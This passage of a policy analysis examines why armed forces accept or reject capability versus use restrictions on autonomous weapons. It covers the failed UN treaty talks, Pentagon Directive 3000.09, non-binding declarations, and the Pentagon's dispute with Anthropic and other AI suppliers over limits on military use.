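At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Most states wanted a mandate for these negotiations, but it needed consensus, and the talks failed early on 21 November after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that the Guardian attributed the failure to Russian objections. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous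 weapons* (2026) attributes it to both American and Russian opposition.

Under the mandate the conference adopted, states are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the group will continue drafting until 2028. The conference asked the group to recommend whether the document should be binding. The French news agency AFP described the result more favourably, as a path towards an international agreement, in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

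Since 2023 the group's mandate had been to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. The new mandate goes further and lets the group write the instrument itself. But Russia and the United States will have to consent before the group can recommend making it binding or restore the clause on making and stockpiling.

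## What armed forces accept and refuse

In some major decisions, the American military has accepted capability restrictions but rejected use restrictions. These decisions do not fit the common view in arms control that armed forces prefer use restrictions because they can keep the weapon. In 1987, the United States agreed to scrap a whole class of nuclear missile, but it has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. In its mine policy of December 2025, the Pentagon set no geographic limits on use but still barred its forces from buying mines that do not destroy themselves.

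### What each design costs an army

A ban on possession leaves an army unable to reply in kind if a rival secretly keeps the weapon and uses it. The ban also makes training against the weapon harder, unless members may keep a few samples.

A ban on possession places no demands on a commander in battle, but a use restriction does. A conditional rule may protect a bridge or a headquarters that the law would otherwise allow the army to attack. It exposes officers to prosecution or discipline for decisions they made in seconds. It can also slow them down. An operator who needs 15 seconds to check a target can approve eight in two minutes. If 40 attack drones arrive in those two minutes, a defender who must approve every shot needs five operators. Adding operators doesn't help against a missile that appears ten seconds before impact, because none of them could finish the check in time.

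If a total ban on use and a ban on possession both hold, an army fights without the weapon either way. The difference lies in what happens when the enemy cheats. Let x₁ be the chance that the enemy breaks a ban on use during a war, and h₁ the harm this does to an army that has the weapon ready and can reply. Let x₂ and h₂ be the same quantities under a ban on possession, and k the cost of keeping a weapon that the army may never fire. The army is better off under the ban on possession as long as

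x₂ × h₂ < x₁ × h₁ + k

Suppose cheating does 40 units of harm to an army that has kept the weapon and can reply, and 100 to one that has given it up and cannot. Keeping the weapon adds a burden of 5 units. If the enemy has a 30 percent chance of breaking a ban on use, the army's expected loss under that ban is 17 units (30 percent of 40, plus 5). The army should then prefer a ban on possession if it reduces the chance of cheating below 17 percent. Inspectors who watch the enemy destroy its stocks might achieve that. If the weapon is software that the enemy can hide and reload, the chance might stay near 30 percent, and the expected loss under a ban on possession would be about 30 units, almost twice the loss under a ban on use.

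An army that does not want to use a weapon first may still want to keep it because it cannot check what its rival has kept. The right to retaliate is less useful for autonomous weapons because their use is hard to prove. An army that expects a large advantage from using a weapon will reject a ban on its use as well as a ban on its possession.

### China's two categories

In April 2018, China told the United Nations expert group that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Breaking Defense's *Should We Ban ‘Killer Robots’?* notes that China did not want to ban research, development or production. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, pointed out at the time that the Chinese air force had publicised a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day. She described China's approach as strategic ambiguity.

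The two announcements are compatible. Under its nuclear no-first-use pledge, China also keeps the weapon and renounces only an action. But a government that expected to lose a race in autonomous weapons could make the same offer to slow its rivals, and one that expected to win could make it because the offer would not slow its own laboratories.

In a working paper of 2022, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. The paper lists five features of an unacceptable weapon:

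- It is lethal.
- It carries out its whole task without human intervention.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions and the target.
- It can learn on its own and extend its functions beyond what people expect.

China proposed that states prohibit such weapons. Under its proposal, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as people keep it under control, can suspend it at any time and can use it in line with the law of war.

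Critics read the ban as covering only weapons that have all five features. A manufacturer could then move a weapon out of the banned category by adding an off switch, even if no operator would have time to press it. The ban would cover almost nothing that an army wants to build, like the December 2025 draft's clause on weapons without a lawful use. China's distinction is therefore weak evidence of whether its armed forces would accept a real capability restriction.

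### Directive 3000.09

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the United States does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons. Defence officials have said that the country may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do. The government also argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can spare civilians by making attacks more accurate. If so, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

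The Pentagon regulates autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, an internal order that it issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment," which vary with the weapon and the situation. People must decide how, when, where and why the weapon will be used and determine that this use is lawful, but they don't have to control it by hand or approve each target.

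Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from an operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must test it again.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three top officials before formal development begins, and from three before they enter service. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this senior review for "urgent military need". Defensive guns like the Phalanx are exempt from it if a sailor supervises them.

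The directive sets conditions for approving autonomous weapons but does not permanently ban any of them. The Pentagon can accept it because its own officials decide what "appropriate" means and can rewrite the text. For the same reason, it gives foreign governments little assurance. Congress gets more information because the law requires the Pentagon to notify it of waivers and changes to the directive, and to report yearly until 2029 on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons.

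### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the rapid progress of AI as the reason. It also says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy".

The deadline passed on 3 September. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua article that cites the Washington Post, reports that the government had not published a new version by late September. None appears to have come out by early December either, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Its requirements for reliable performance and human judgement resemble some of the provisions that American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed from the United Nations draft in early September.

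Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that hastily revising the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could endanger American troops. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he argued that weaker reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy who knew this might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident. These are military reasons to limit use, and they apply even if no other country accepts limits.

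The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June. The bill would write the human judgement requirement and the review process into law. Operators would have to be able to stop a weapon, and weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. These records could reveal an error made before the operator saw the target, which the sealed-record proposal would have missed, but they would be for American overseers, not foreign inspectors. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

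The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Republicans and Democrats on the committee could agree on the bill partly because it restricts how the armed forces build and use autonomous weapons without banning any of these weapons.

The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November 2026 calls for an initial capability by October 2027 and for the services to set up career fields in robotics. The command will cover remotely controlled weapons as well as autonomous ones. As with mines, the more planners rely on these weapons, the more armed forces will have to give up under a ban on possession.

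### Political declarations

Governments have found it easier to agree on promises without legal force. In November 2023, the United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. They say they should review the legality of AI weapons, have senior officials oversee the riskiest ones, train their users, test them throughout their service life and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration does not prohibit any weapon or kind of attack. An earlier draft called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

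A separate series of summits, known as REAIM, has produced three texts on military AI. None is binding.

| Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 states by November 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | Yes | No |
| Principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | No | No |

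Russia has not endorsed any of them. The A Coruña text affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourages testing, training, clear chains of command and some sharing of information about national oversight. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while rivals moved ahead.

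The falling support is hard to attribute to military disadvantage. The texts add little to what the American directive already requires, and the United States signed the first three. It refused to sign in 2026, after a change of government. A country's position on military AI may therefore depend as much on who is in office as on which restrictions its officers think they can accept.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

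The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested whether a military would accept a software supplier's limits on use. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Anthropic's limits on the military's use of its model as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model. The limits therefore had the same weakness as a treaty between states that lacks verification.

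In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

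Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. By the company's undisputed account, Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would exclude it as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

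Two courts, applying different laws, then reached different conclusions. On 27 August, the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The court found that the company had no access to models it had delivered, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation.

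On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second exclusion, based on a 2018 law on government purchasing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), two of the three judges held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in the continued use of Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three rulings that favoured the executive.

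Neither ruling obliges the Pentagon to accept a supplier's limits. Even the California court wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. The courts disagreed about what the Pentagon may do to a company that refuses its terms.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sets out the military's side for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He argues that a company may decline government business, but that it creates operational uncertainty if it supplies a vital system while reserving control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, testified, for example, that Anthropic told the department in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, a commander who needed an exception during an attack would have depended on the company's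 response to that call.

Anthropic compared its limits to technical advice about what its models could safely do. Armed forces routinely follow such advice from other manufacturers, for example on how fast to fly an aircraft. But a pilot who exceeds the recommended speed in an emergency does not breach a contract, as an officer who used Claude in an autonomous weapon would have done.

The dispute is evidence against the view that armed forces readily accept restrictions on use. The Pentagon refused a narrow restriction even though it could keep the software and nobody could check how it used the software. In public, it objected mostly to an outside company setting the limit. A supplier's limit also binds only the supplier's own customer, so China and Russia would not have had to restrain themselves in return. The Pentagon might judge a treaty with the same content differently, but its recent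 position in the United Nations talks gives little reason to expect that.

### Limits built into the deployment

Fortune (2026) reports that another supplier, Google, agreed to the Pentagon's wording, "any lawful purpose", and that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. At least one of these companies, OpenAI, also relies on technical limits.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company provides its models only through the cloud and does not install them on *edge devices*, such as computers inside drones or other weapons. OpenAI runs its own safety filters, can update them, and has security-cleared staff working with the department. It presents these arrangements as better protection than a usage policy.

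OpenAI's cloud limit resembles a capability restriction, because the Pentagon does not receive a copy of the model that it could load onto a drone. OpenAI can also see some of what happens on its system, which Anthropic could not. A drone that loses its radio link could not reach a model in a data centre, but one that keeps its link could in principle receive targets from it. OpenAI therefore goes too far when it concludes that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because these would require software on the weapon itself. The limit also would not prevent the model from recommending targets to a person, as Maven reportedly did before the strike on the Minab school.

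OpenAI's contract adds less protection than its technical limits. It bars using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement but not control over each attack, so the clause prohibits little by itself. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so relaxing the directive later would not weaken the contract.

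Google has accepted weaker terms. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* cites a report in The Information that the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with the "full discretion" that OpenAI says it keeps over its safety mechanisms.

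| Supplier | Limit on autonomous weapons | How the supplier could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its exclusion | No lethal autonomous warfare | Through the contract only, without seeing how the military used the model |
| OpenAI | No independent direction of such weapons where existing rules require human control | By keeping the model in the cloud, running its own filters and ending the contract after a violation |
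| Google | The model "should not be used for" such weapons without appropriate human oversight and control | It has no veto and must help adjust its filters on request |

The June memorandum may threaten OpenAI's approach. It instructs agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or degrade or materially modify it without the government's approval. Taken literally, this would cover filters that a supplier can tighten on its own. It is unclear whether the Pentagon will apply the order to OpenAI this way. If it does, it will have rejected suppliers' technical limits as well as their contractual ones.

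### What officers think

The senior officials who speak for armed forces in these disputes may see the weapons differently from the officers who would use them. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, said he had never met a Western commander who wanted a weapon that chose its own target. In his view, such a commander would be handing responsibility for a possible war crime to a machine. But a former defence official told Breaking Defense that the military objected to AI that sets its own objectives, not to AI with a narrow task such as shooting down missiles.

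Surveys are somewhat better evidence than such anecdotes. Jai Galliott, Bianca Baggiarini and Sean Rupka surveyed nearly 1,000 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy about working with robots. The trainees were much more willing to serve alongside robots under human control than alongside lethal ones that acted entirely on their own. Most had never commanded troops, so they could hardly judge how much a limit would hinder forces in battle.

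Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and researcher, surveyed experienced officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in 2023. He varied whether a hypothetical AI system helped with tactical or strategic decisions and how closely people supervised it. Both factors affected the officers' attitudes. Officers sometimes supported using a system they did not trust, so their distrust of a weapon does not mean they would want to give it up.

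These studies measured attitudes to the technology. No published survey appears to have asked officers to choose between a ban on possessing autonomous weapons and a limit on using them. Researchers could describe the same weapon and enemy to several groups of officers, varying the type of rule and the chance that inspectors would detect a violation. If officers reject a ban on possession mainly because they fear that an enemy would hide weapons, their support should rise sharply when inspections are reliable. If support stays low, they probably want to use the weapon themselves.
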